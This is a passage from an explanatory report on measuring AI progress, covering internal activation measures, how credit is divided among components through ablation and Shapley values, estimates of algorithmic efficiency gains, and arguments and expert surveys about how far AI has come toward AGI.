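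Vafa and colleagues have some evidence that the difference matters in practice. They trained several kinds of network on the board game Othello. The networks that scored better on the inductive bias probe were also better at learning new tasks about the board, such as judging which player has more pieces. The method's main limitation is that the evaluator must know the correct world model in advance. That is possible for planets and board games, but nobody has a list of the states that determine whether a legal memo is good.

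### No agreed target value

Nobody knows what effective rank a good model should have, whereas a higher benchmark score or a lower loss is normally an improvement. Higher scores went with a lower effective rank in the eight profiled models, but a lower loss usually went with a higher effective rank in the 108 models that Kulkarni and colleagues trained. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compared layers within models and found that layers with a higher effective rank represented colours more as people perceive them, with correlations mostly between 0.76 and 0.99.

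These studies measured different parts of the models, so they don't contradict each other, but together they show that neither a higher nor a lower participation ratio is always better. Before dividing by the number of eigenvalues, the ratio is 1 when the activations vary along a single line, and pure noise spread evenly in every direction would get the maximum. A rise in a model's participation ratio therefore doesn't show progress.

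### Comparing different designs

Even a target value would be hard to apply across model families. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found activations of about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but those in Llama-3-8B reached only 30 to 40. In models with such extreme values, one or two directions can account for 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers, while other models need hundreds. Latent Performance Profiling found that activations become more compact in the middle layers of all eight models and interpreted this as a bottleneck in how they process information. A few extreme values may partly explain the compactness in some of those models.

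A small sample also lowers the measured participation ratio. If a model spreads its activations evenly over 1,000 dimensions, a sample of 100 activations can vary in at most 100 directions, so the measured ratio will be at most a tenth of the true one. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) presents a correction for this bias. The corrected estimates for a large language model stayed stable as the sample size changed.

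Noise can push the estimate the other way. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) averaged each token's activations across many contexts, and noise in these averages made the activations seem to use more dimensions than they did. The variance behind this noise differed by a factor of 700 between versions of a model trained from different random starting values, so one fixed correction would not suit them all. The rankings in Latent Performance Profiling stayed broadly the same with between 10 and 1,000 texts. This makes the rankings more trustworthy than the values, but it doesn't remove a bias that affects some model families more than others.

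### Models that outsiders cannot open

Companies seldom let outsiders see the activations of their leading models, so the evidence comes from small open ones. Latent Performance Profiling studies models with up to 14 billion parameters, and Kulkarni and colleagues trained models with up to 75 million. It is unknown whether these findings hold for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

*From Associations to Activations* tested a partial workaround for this. The researchers had eight models choose the most closely related words from given options and also associate freely, which produced over 17.5 million responses. They then used the responses to predict how similar the words were in the models' activations. The forced choices predicted this better than free association, and the predictions held for words the researchers had kept back. A model's behaviour alone can therefore reveal part of how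 it represents word meanings internally, though outsiders cannot check the result for a closed model. An inductive bias probe also needs no activations, but outsiders can use it only if the company lets them fine-tune the model.

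## Working out how much one change contributed

Scores and internal measurements describe a finished system, which is the product of many decisions. In *Claims and Challenges in Evaluating Human-Level Intelligent Systems*, Laird, Wray and colleagues (2009) divided a system into its architecture (the fixed structure it uses for every task), the knowledge its builders supply and the knowledge it learns from experience. They found that it is often difficult to tell how much each contributes to the system's behaviour. A system might perform well more because its builders cleverly engineered the supplied knowledge than because of the architecture the researchers meant to test.

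A project sponsored by the US Air Force Research Laboratory had already met this problem when it compared four architectures on a few tasks. One lesson was that it is hard to control for what each system knows at the start. If one chess program beats another but also came with a library of openings, the win is weak evidence for its architecture. Giving both programs the same library may not be possible, because two architectures can represent knowledge in very different ways. Laird and colleagues note that the comparison is usually easy within one architecture, since researchers can run the system with and without a piece of knowledge.

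Language models learn from text that their developers choose, so the distinction between supplied and learned knowledge is less clear for them. But researchers still face the problem of working out how much each change contributed to a model's performance.

### Credit that depends on the order

Ablation means removing or reverting one component to see what it contributed, as the engineers in the earlier example did with their assistant's memory. The measured contribution depends on what else is in the system. Suppose a system scores 10 without components A and B, 12 with A alone, 15 with B alone and 40 with both.

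If the engineers add A first, the score rises from 10 to 12, so A gets 2 points of credit. If they add A after B, the score rises from 15 to 40, so A gets 25. B gets 5 points if it is added first and 28 if it is added after A. Ablation measures each component as if it had been added last, so it credits A with 25 points and B with 28. These credits total 53 points, although the two components together added only 30.

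Components that do the same job cause the opposite error. If A alone raises the score from 10 to 40, B alone does too, and the system still scores 40 with both, ablation measures each one's contribution as zero. An engineer who acted on both results would remove both components and lose 30 points.

Banks have the same problem when they explain why a new forecast differs from the last one. They commonly replace the old inputs with new ones, one at a time, and record how much the forecast changes at each step. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) points out that the steps always add up to the full difference, but that changing their order can materially change each input's share.

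A solution from game theory, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, is to average a component's contribution over every possible order of adding the components. In the example, A's Shapley value is (2 + 25) ÷ 2, or 13.5, and B's is (5 + 28) ÷ 2, or 16.5. They add up to 30, the total gain from both. A adds 2 points on its own and B adds 5. The other 23 appear only when both are present, and the Shapley value gives each component half of them.

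That even split is a convention that no experiment could confirm or refute. It is useful for dividing credit, but it can mislead an engineer who is deciding whether to add or remove A. A's share is 13.5 points, but removing A from the finished system would lose 25, and adding it to the bare system would gain 2. Researchers who believe in cognitive synergy, the hypothesis that general intelligence needs several components working together, expect such gaps to be common.

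### Testing every combination

Exact Shapley values require a score for every combination of components. Two components give 4 combinations, five give 32 and ten give 1,024, so the method is practical only for small numbers of components or tests that take little compute. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 versions of an agent with five optional components. The agent used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and answered 100 questions from each of two benchmarks. HotpotQA has questions that require combining several facts, and GSM8K has grade-school math word problems. Scores run from 0 to 1.

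| Component | Shapley value on HotpotQA | Shapley value on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Using tools | +0.177 | +0.194 |
| Step-by-step reasoning instructions | +0.028 | +0.023 |
| Reflecting on its work after each step | +0.004 | +0.065 |
| Memory | −0.016 | +0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 |

Planning made the agent worse on average in both tests. Over ten repeated runs on HotpotQA, the agent averaged 0.233 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five components. A developer who added the components one by one, assuming each would help a little, would have ended up with the weaker version.

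The values also depend on the model. Adding reflection to tool use lowered the small model's HotpotQA score by 0.072 in one run, but raised the score of a model with 70 billion parameters by the same amount. Liu ran the larger model only once, and single runs are noisy. For example, the small model with tools alone scored 0.284 in one run, 0.051 above its average. That 0.051 gap is larger than the HotpotQA value of any component except tool use.

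Switching a component off is impossible when the change is spread through a model's parameters, as it is after reinforcement learning. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *CO-GRAFT*, instead had the old and new versions of a model write parts of the same answer. They divided a search agent's work into four roles: reasoning, deciding whether to search or answer, writing the search query, and writing the final answer. They tried all 16 ways of assigning these roles to the two versions.

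For one model with 3 billion parameters, training raised the share of factual questions answered correctly from 15.8% to 45.2%. Reasoning got 70% of the credit for this gain, the final answer 17%, the decision to search 7% and the query 6%. For a larger model of the same family, the final answer got 38% of the credit, but this fell to −5% when Chandradevan and colleagues used more lenient scoring. The original rule required an exact match in the right format, and the larger model had apparently learned mostly the format when it learned to write answers. Credit can therefore change with the scoring rule as well as with the order.

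### Converting improvements into compute

Test points are an awkward unit for measuring contributions because a point represents a larger improvement on some parts of the scale than on others. Researchers who study training methods usually express an improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. If the old method needs 8 × 10²⁰ calculations to reach a loss of 2.5 and the new one needs 2 × 10²⁰, the gain is 4×.

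To measure how much a new method contributed, researchers train models of several sizes with the old method and the new one, and plot loss against compute. They then choose a target loss and compare how much compute each method takes to reach it. If one method is four times as efficient at every size, the choice of target doesn't affect the result, but otherwise it can affect it a great deal. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) estimated that the compute needed to classify images with 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% accuracy halved every 0.67 months, or about 20 days.

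Ablation experiments with language models suggest that the combined compute-equivalent gain from several changes is often smaller than the product of their individual gains. For example, if one change makes training twice as efficient and another makes it three times as efficient, adopting both may yield a gain of less than 6×.

### Looking for a gain of 22,000×

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that better methods had made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient in roughly a decade. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find the changes responsible. They reverted the components of a small modern Transformer, with 3.6 million parameters, one at a time.

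Most of the changes contributed little. A newer activation function (the formula that each unit of the network applies to its input) gave 1.17×, and a newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44×. The common schedules for adjusting the size of each training step differed by less than 5%. Larger gains came from moving normalisation (a step that keeps activations within a manageable range) earlier in each layer, which gave 1.87×, and from a better algorithm for updating the parameters, which gave 1.67×.

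The researchers then reverted four components together. The separate results predicted a combined gain of 3.55×, but the measured gain was only 1.33×. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network that most language models used before 2017. Multiplying all the separate gains predicted an advantage of 21.7×, but the measured advantage was 7.9×.

Gundlach and colleagues explain the shortfall by analogy with a car. An old engine may run worse in a modern car than in its original one, because the parts around it weren't designed for it. Someone who tests each old part this way will overestimate how much each new part contributed. The same error credited A and B with 53 points out of 30. The size of the shortfall is uncertain because the measured gains come from curves fitted to many models. Individual training runs give 2.7× instead of 1.33×, and 5.9× instead of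 7.9×, but both are still below the predictions.

### Gains that grow with scale

A gain of 7.9× is far smaller than 22,000×. Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than 100× in small models, even after adding generous estimates from other studies for changes they had not tested, such as better data. They therefore tested whether the gains grow with compute by training Transformers of up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to 20.5 million.

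The Transformer's advantage did grow. At a loss of 5.3 it was 7.9×, and at a loss of 4.4, which takes more compute to reach, it was 29×. The reason is the slope of the scaling laws. After subtracting the loss that no model can avoid, the researchers fitted these two curves, where C is compute:

Transformer: loss = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: loss = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The Transformer's loss falls faster as C rises. With these exponents, every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles the Transformer's advantage. By contrast, the modern Transformer and the version with four components reverted had almost the same slope, so the gain from those four changes is about the same at every scale.

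Extending the curves to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² calculations, gives a total gain of about 3,360×. The table breaks down this gain.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352× | 72% |
| A better balance of parameters and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Other changes | 2.6× | 12% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. The natural logarithm of 352 is 5.86, which is 72% of 8.12, the natural logarithm of 3,360. The better balance is the correction that Hoffmann's team made to Kaplan's scaling law in 2022, and its benefit also grows at large scale. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the total. The "other changes" are the small changes from the ablations and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token and have an estimated gain of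 2×.

The large-scale figures are extrapolations. The experiments took three days on eight graphics cards, and the 2023 level is more than 10,000 times the compute of the largest runs. When the researchers changed the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, while keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ calculations, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. A review by Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, calls an earlier extrapolation from the same research heroic; that one gave over 20,000× at 10²³ calculations. Nobody has much experience of tuning large LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. The measured rise from 7.9× to 29× is good evidence that some gains depend on scale, but the figure of 352× is much less secure.

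### Exponential progress and no progress

If gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the method chosen as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers in which each model uses more compute than the last and nothing else changes. The gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, even though nobody has invented anything new. The gain over ordinary Transformers stays at 2×, so the rate of progress measured against that baseline is zero.

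This undermines a common way of measuring algorithmic progress, which is to treat it as whatever growth in capability compute doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity. The usual model is:

capability = A × T

Here T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. The paper contrasts it with an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to exploit them:

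capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose A stays at 8. When T is 4, capability is 4 × 4, or 16. When T rises to 8, capability is 8 × 8, or 64. A researcher who used the usual model would divide capability by compute, get 4 and then 8, and wrongly conclude that algorithms had become twice as good, when only compute had changed. If developers then kept compute at 8, even much better algorithms would not raise capability.

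The paper presents the usual model as proven wrong. Experiments on such small models don't prove that, but a forecaster should take the possibility seriously. Someone who expects automated research to speed up algorithmic progress is assuming that new ideas produced the past gains. If growing compute produced most of those gains, adding researchers would help less.

### Rival estimates from past models

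Most estimates of algorithmic progress come from records of existing models instead of experiments. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues used the losses of 231 language models on standard texts such as Wikipedia articles. They fitted a scaling law that treats each year's algorithmic progress as equivalent to having more parameters and training data. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months), which is a reduction of about 2.8 times each year.

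Projecting this trend from 2014 to 2023 gives the 22,000× figure. The study's data contain no direct example of even a 10,000× gain, because nobody trained models with enormous compute using 2014 methods. Compute grew about a million-fold over the same period. In a Shapley analysis, compute accounted for 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance, and algorithms accounted for the rest. The study's estimate for the Transformer was only about 7×, with almost no change between 10²² and 10²⁵ calculations. Its estimate of steady yearly progress probably includes some of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to the Transformer's growing advantage.

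Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, identifies another problem with the 2024 study, which assumes that all companies have equally good algorithms in any given year. In reality some are ahead, and the quality of a company's algorithms may affect how much data and compute it uses. If companies with better algorithms also use more data, the analysis attributes some of the algorithms' effect to the data. If they use less data because they are already ahead, the analysis makes the opposite error. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year could appear as 16.5% or as 93%, depending on which pattern held.

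Some evidence suggests that the 2024 study overstated progress. It estimated the exponent that describes how loss falls with more data at about 0.04, but in controlled experiments the exponent is about 0.37. The rate of progress is calculated by dividing by this exponent, so it could be about nine times too high. Whitfill calls this a first pass, and the full correction is implausible because dividing the growth rate by nine would shrink 22,000× to about 3×, less than the 7.9× that Gundlach and colleagues measured directly in tiny models.

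A later estimate uses the capability scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of losses. Ho and colleagues assumed in their 2025 paper that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

capability = k × log(compute) + b

Better algorithms raise b. The researchers found k by comparing models of different sizes within each of three Llama families, since models in the same family share methods and data. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

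Because k is in the exponent, small differences in it change the result a lot. The Llama 2 family alone gives 4× a year and the Llama 3.1 family gives 20×, and each family has only four models. The full range is 1× to 50×. The formula also assumes that a better algorithm is equally useful at every scale, which the researchers could not check.

Researchers sometimes estimate efficiency gains by comparing two models that perform about equally well. Epoch AI shows how badly this can go wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that were a monthly trend, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, every year. But the two companies had been using different methods all along, so the comparison shows a difference between companies rather than a month of progress.

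The published estimates also include the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and Epoch AI's best guess, which is meant to cover later stages of training. The table compares the estimates.

| Source | Basis | Yearly cut in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Losses of 231 models | About 2.8× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Combined benchmark scores | About 6×, range 1× to 50× |
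| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated | About 2.1× |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Earlier research | 2× to 6× |
| Epoch AI | Judgement after reviewing the evidence | About 10×, range 2× to 50× |

Some of these figures cover only pretraining, while others include whatever helped a model score well on benchmarks. A rate of several times a year is reasonable for the leading models, but differences in the yearly rate compound. Over six years, 2.1× a year becomes 86×, and 10× a year becomes 1,000,000×. Epoch AI finds the larger result hard to believe for GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart and have fairly similar designs.

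### Better data

Better training data could account for some of that difference. Gundlach and colleagues did not run experiments on data, and the 2024 study could not distinguish better data from better use of it. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the two separately. They collected published recipes for building models and public collections of training text from 2019 to 2025. They trained models from scratch on combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ calculations. Losses on different training texts aren't comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

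Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text gave a 12.0× compute gain, while replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one gave 3.7×. Patel and Han conclude that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent, because the sum of a recipe effect and a data effect explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But effects that add up in benchmark points do not necessarily multiply in compute. Changing both together gave 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. Multiplying the separate gains gives 44×, which overstates the total about threefold, much as multiplying did in the ablation experiments.

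The 12.0× figure may not hold for the leading models. Small models have little capacity and benefit from carefully filtered text, while very large ones may do better with more text of lower average quality. The figure also depends on the benchmarks, which mostly test ordinary English prose. The Pile, a collection that includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than an older collection of web pages, but a coding test might have reversed that order.

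### What a compute-equivalent gain misses

Most of these estimates also leave out much of what happens after pretraining. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the first reasoning models brought a gain equivalent to about 10× more training compute on some benchmarks, but companies publish too little about the compute they use for post-training for anyone to establish a trend. Reasoning models also need more compute for every answer, which measures of training compute don't include.

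Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, makes a change's contribution even harder to measure. DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's performance and took about 3% of the compute to train. That is about a 33-fold reduction for the student alone, but the student couldn't have been trained without the teacher, so the two together took about 103% of the teacher's compute. Distillation helps someone who already has the teacher and wants a cheaper model, but it doesn't help a company build a model more capable than any that exists.

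Some inventions save little compute but make a larger training run possible. Without them, the run might crash, exceed the available memory or take far too long. Patel and Han suspect that work on model design contributed mainly in this way. Suppose a new form of normalisation prevents a large run from failing but saves no compute in small models. Tests on small models would measure its gain as 1×, meaning no improvement, even though the large model could not be trained without it.

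Small experiments can even rank two methods in the wrong order. The fitted curves for the LSTM and the Transformer, if extended to smaller amounts of computation, cross at around 10¹³ calculations, and below that the LSTM would be better. That is far outside the range of the fit, but Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility that some methods do worse in small models and better in large ones. A laboratory that tests ideas only in small models and keeps only those that improve results there would discard such methods.

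Other ideas help only after someone improves them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of multi-query attention, a 2019 change that greatly reduced the memory a Transformer needs for long texts. It performed worse than the original design on texts of the same length, so a 2019 ablation that compared the two at equal length would have made the change look harmful. Later versions recovered most of the lost performance and kept the low memory use, which made long texts practical.

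## Estimating how much of the way to AGI has been covered

Training methods can become thousands of times more efficient without showing whether AGI is close. To express progress toward AGI as a percentage, researchers need a starting point, an end point and a scale between them. Composite indexes provide a scale but no end point.

Researchers who met in 2009 to draw up a roadmap to AGI had no well-defined starting point and no agreed destination (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012, *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*). They chose to follow human development from birth to adulthood and placed test scenarios along it as milestones, but did not say which routes connect the milestones.

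Goertzel (2008), in *AGI Intelligence Testing*, thought it would not be so hard to tell when someone had achieved human-level AGI, but much harder to assess the steps towards it. He seems to have been too optimistic about recognizing AGI, since two company leaders announced in 2026 that it had arrived but named no definition or test.

### What "halfway" could mean

Suppose AGI means a 50% success rate on tasks that take a skilled person a working year, or about 2,000 hours. METR's time horizons start at 2 seconds for GPT-2 and reach about 110 minutes for o3. By this measure, o3 had covered 0.09% of the distance in hours but 54% in doublings, because 2 seconds must double 11.7 times to reach 110 minutes and 21.8 times to reach 2,000 hours. The share of doublings is more useful for predicting when AGI will arrive, if each doubling takes about as long as the last.

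A percentage of tasks is easier to understand, but it doesn't convert neatly into time either. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent thought machines could already do 21.5% of the tasks people do for pay, and could do 40% in five years and 60% in ten. The median forecasts gave even odds of reaching 90% in 25 years and 99% in 50. On these figures, AI would pass 50% after about seven and a half years, but would need more than forty more years to reach 99%.

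The end point can also move. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* argues that each success expands people's idea of what human-level AI involves, so the end point recedes almost as fast as AI approaches it. Suppose researchers list ten abilities that AGI needs, and AI has four of them, or 40%. Ten years later AI has eight, but the researchers have added fifteen more that they had taken for granted. AI's share has fallen to 32%, although it has twice as many abilities as before.

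Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* mentions a less charitable explanation from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who argues that whenever machines meet the definition of "real intelligence," people change it to keep the term for themselves. Either way, percentages from different years are comparable only if they use the same list.

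### An argument that partial progress can't be measured

Goertzel and Wigmore suspected that a lack of good tests was not the only reason partial progress toward AGI is hard to measure. Their 2011 essay starts from cognitive synergy, the hypothesis that human-level intelligence depends on several components working together. In their simplified example, a system with all ten necessary components reaches human level, one with eight is badly impaired, and one with six or seven can hardly do anything. They did not believe in a literal list of ten, and they expected that several different sets of components could work, but they thought any real AGI would behave roughly like this.

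Synergy alone does not rule out a test, because a system that can hardly do anything might still do slightly more than competing systems. So Goertzel and Wigmore add a stronger premise, tricky cognitive synergy. Under this premise, for any given task, someone could build a much simpler program that does the task much better than six of the ten components would. They find this plausible because a component that has to cooperate with many others must be more flexible than one that works alone, and is therefore harder to build. They found this while working on the AGI system OpenCog.

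Goertzel and Wigmore conclude from these premises that a narrow program will beat a partly finished AGI on any test. Suppose a finished AGI would score 95 on a test of understanding stories, a version with only six of its ten components would score 20, and a program written for the test would score 60. A team that abandoned its AGI project at the six-component stage and wrote the narrow program would triple its score while moving away from its goal. Since two thirds of an AGI may be as little use as two thirds of a brain, they advise developers not to worry much about producing impressive intermediate results.

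The conclusion doesn't follow for tests that contain many tasks. According to the premise, some narrow program does better on each task, but it need not be the same program each time. Suppose a partial AGI scores 40 on each of 100 tasks, while a narrow program scores 90 on one and zero on the others. The narrow program averages 0.9. Someone could combine 100 such programs, one for each task, and average 90. But if the examiner then sets 20 new tasks of other kinds, the combined program scores zero, while the partial AGI may still score 40.

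Russell Wallace made a similar point on a mailing list after the essay appeared, and proposed a compound test of many different tasks. Goertzel replied that the ranking would depend on how the examiner weighted the tasks, and that a "grab-bag of specialized programs" would win until the AGI was rather advanced. But he conceded that using varied, unannounced tasks might prevent this and other forms of cheating. He predicted that most AGI programs would do very badly on such a test until they were nearly complete, and that their scores would then jump and keep rising steadily.

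### Small changes with large effects

In a comment on the essay, Richard Loosemore said he thought the difficulty was worse than its authors supposed. He pictured one space containing every possible mechanism and another containing every possible behaviour. Developers hope that systems with slightly different behaviour also have slightly different mechanisms, because then they can improve a system through small adjustments. Loosemore expected this to fail often. A slightly better system might have a completely different design, so a team could get results close to success while still being far from the design it needs.

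His remedy was to stay close to the design of the human mind, where evolution had presumably found a region in which small changes have small effects. To measure progress, he wanted to see how a system had acquired its skills. He would take a coffee-making robot seriously only if the same system had a history of learning that led up to making coffee. Goertzel answered that a developer could program the finished skill and have the robot reveal it in stages.

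The neuropsychologist Tom Michael recognised the problem from his own work. Planning depends on several mental processes, so a test can reliably show that a patient plans badly after a brain injury without showing which process the injury damaged. He also described injuries that impair only one function. Those cases count somewhat against the strict version of synergy, because a person can lose a component and develop a specific weakness while keeping most other abilities.

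### Protection from bad news

If a project with six good components and a project with no prospects both fail every test, then failing a test is no evidence against either. By this argument, an investor who thinks a project has a 20% chance of being on the right path should still think so after ten failed demonstrations. Goertzel and Wigmore write that they do not want to avoid testing their software and would welcome a good measure of partial progress. But the investor would hear the same argument from a project with no prospects, so their sincerity doesn't help the investor.

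Because this protection stops results from counting against a project, it also stops them from counting in its favor. A developer who believes in synergy can get better evidence by predicting something that would be surprising without it. If the hypothesis is right, the ninth component should add much more than the third did, and ablations can measure such interactions. Goertzel accepted that progress is measurable for people who already trust a particular design, and a failed prediction of this kind would give them a reason to trust it less.

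### What language models did to the argument

Language models are strong evidence against the claim that narrow programs always beat general ones. Their scores on very different benchmarks have mostly risen together, and they now do many jobs that once needed separate software. Chinchilla, trained mainly on text, compressed photographs better than a format designed for images. A tiny specialised model beat o3 by a factor of more than ten on ARC-AGI-2, but within two years the best general models had overtaken every entry in the contest for specialised models.

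The way developers train these models also counts against Loosemore. Training makes a huge number of tiny adjustments to the parameters, each meant to improve the predictions slightly. This could not work if small changes to a mechanism usually had wild effects on its behaviour. His worry may still apply to the choice of design, which developers can't adjust so gradually. But language models are not close copies of the human mind, so developers evidently didn't need to copy it to find a design that small steps can improve.

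Goertzel's predicted jump is harder to judge. Scores on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to over 60% in six months, which looks like the pattern he described. But the benchmark's designers chose games that AI did badly at, so scores were bound to start low, and the same family of models had been useful for years before the jump.

The uneven results still support part of the argument. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories. If synergy held as strictly as in the ten-component example, that gap should have severely limited the system, but it was very useful for single tasks. However, the best systems of 2025 failed at nearly all the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. A missing ability seems to matter most when the work is long and varied enough to need every ability at once. One could therefore defend a weaker version of the hypothesis,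 in which partial systems do well on separate tasks and badly on whole jobs. Unlike the original, this version allows tests of partial progress, and it gives reason not to read too much into the easy ones.

### The first-step fallacy

A believer in synergy could also reply that language models aren't partial AGIs at all. They might be very good at what they do, and developing them further might still not lead to AGI.

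The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a general version of this objection in 2012. He used the term "first-step fallacy" for the assumption that AI research has been moving along a continuum towards AGI since its earliest programs, so that any improvement, however small, counts as progress. His brother Stuart compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The monkey does get nearer to the moon and can keep improving for a while, but it can't reach the moon by climbing.

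Melanie Mitchell restated the point in her 2021 paper *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*. The first of the four fallacies she describes is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. She notes that people hailed the chess computer Deep Blue, the quiz program Watson and GPT-3 in turn as steps towards general AI.

Deep Blue and Watson are good examples of the fallacy. Adams and colleagues point out that moving Watson from quiz questions to insurance would have taken significant reprogramming, which they compare to giving a person brain surgery before each new kind of task. They also quote John Laird and Robert Wray, who listed requirements for AGI and warned that a design that meets some of them may be impossible to extend to meet the rest without failing the ones it already meets.

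One practical check is whether the same basic method keeps getting past obstacles that critics named in advance, without a redesign each time. If it does, the method can go further than the critics thought. Language models have passed this check repeatedly. They have needed additions such as reinforcement learning and better harnesses, but nobody had to rebuild them to get from answering quiz questions to doing insurance work. The check can't show that the method will reach AGI, because progress so far gives no evidence of where the method's limits are.

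### Asking for a percentage directly

If no test measures the distance to AGI, researchers can ask experts to estimate it. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson, who had worked in AI until 1993, returned to a conference on probability in AI. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that in twenty years the field had covered 5% to 10% of the distance from its abilities at the start of that period to human level. Over the next five years he asked other experts the same question about their own subfields. He asked them to judge each subfield as people had conceived it twenty years earlier, so that they would not define it by what had since succeeded.

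If progress continues at the same pace, the time left is:

years left = years observed ÷ share covered − years observed

An answer of 5% in twenty years implies a total of 20 ÷ 0.05 = 400 years, of which 380 remain. The table applies the formula to some of the answers.

| Expert | Subfield | Share covered in 20 years | Years left at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | 80 |
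| Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | 180 |
| Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | 380 |
| Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Over 1,980 |
| Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | Over 3,980 |

Two experts on constraint satisfaction, which covers problems such as timetabling, said machines had already reached or passed human level in their field when the twenty years began. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries.

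Cardie's 2013 answer was the most optimistic in the table and implied a date of about 2093. Twelve years later, GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing in the ten-ability AGI Score. Reading and writing are only part of natural language processing, but this result is hard to reconcile with the field still having 68 years to go.

### Why newcomers see a shorter road

The research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers a similar question in 2016. Its *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) extrapolates from both sets of answers to estimate how long after 2020 the median subfield would reach human level.

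| Respondents | Number of answers | Median years left from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's experts | About 15 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the subfield | 8 | 142 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years | 69 | 24 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 |

The figure of 372 comes from a 5% answer in 2012, which implied 380 more years, 8 of which had passed by 2020. The rows could differ widely even if the respondents agreed about the facts. Suppose a subfield stood at 0% in 1996, 5% in 2011 and 20% in 2016. A researcher who joined in 1996 has seen 20 points of progress in twenty years, and at that pace the remaining 80 would take 80 years. One who joined in 2011 has seen 15 points in five years, and at that pace the remaining 80 would take about 27 years. Both are right about the past, but the formula assumes a constant pace and the pace has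 changed. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said that progress in their subfield was accelerating.

Other answers are harder to justify. Researchers who named machine learning as a whole as their subfield gave answers that implied 32 years to human level, while those who named a narrower subfield implied 44. Machine learning as a whole presumably can't reach human level before its parts do, so the estimate for the whole field should not be the shorter one.

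Steady percentage growth can mislead in the same way. Savings that grow by 10% a year take about 72 years to turn $1,000 into $1 million. After 48 years they reach about $100,000, a tenth of the target. Someone who applied Hanson's formula at that point would predict a total of 480 years, but the remaining nine tenths take only 24 more years. A respondent who judges AI by what it can do, while the compute behind it grows exponentially, could make the same error.

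Growth in compute gives another reason to doubt the 372-year figure. In the two decades before Hanson asked, the compute available to AI researchers grew roughly a thousandfold. Continuing at the same pace for another 372 years would repeat that growth more than 18 times, increasing compute by a factor of about 10⁵⁶. All the energy that has ever reached the Earth could not power that much calculation on ordinary computers, however efficient. If human-level AI needs less compute than that, as human brains suggest, then either the 5% estimate was too low or the remaining 95% will go faster.

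In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson still puts human-level AI at least a century away. He thinks progress is unlikely to be "lumpy" enough for AGI to arrive without much warning. Goertzel, by contrast, expected a jump once the last components were in place.

### Two wordings, 69 years apart

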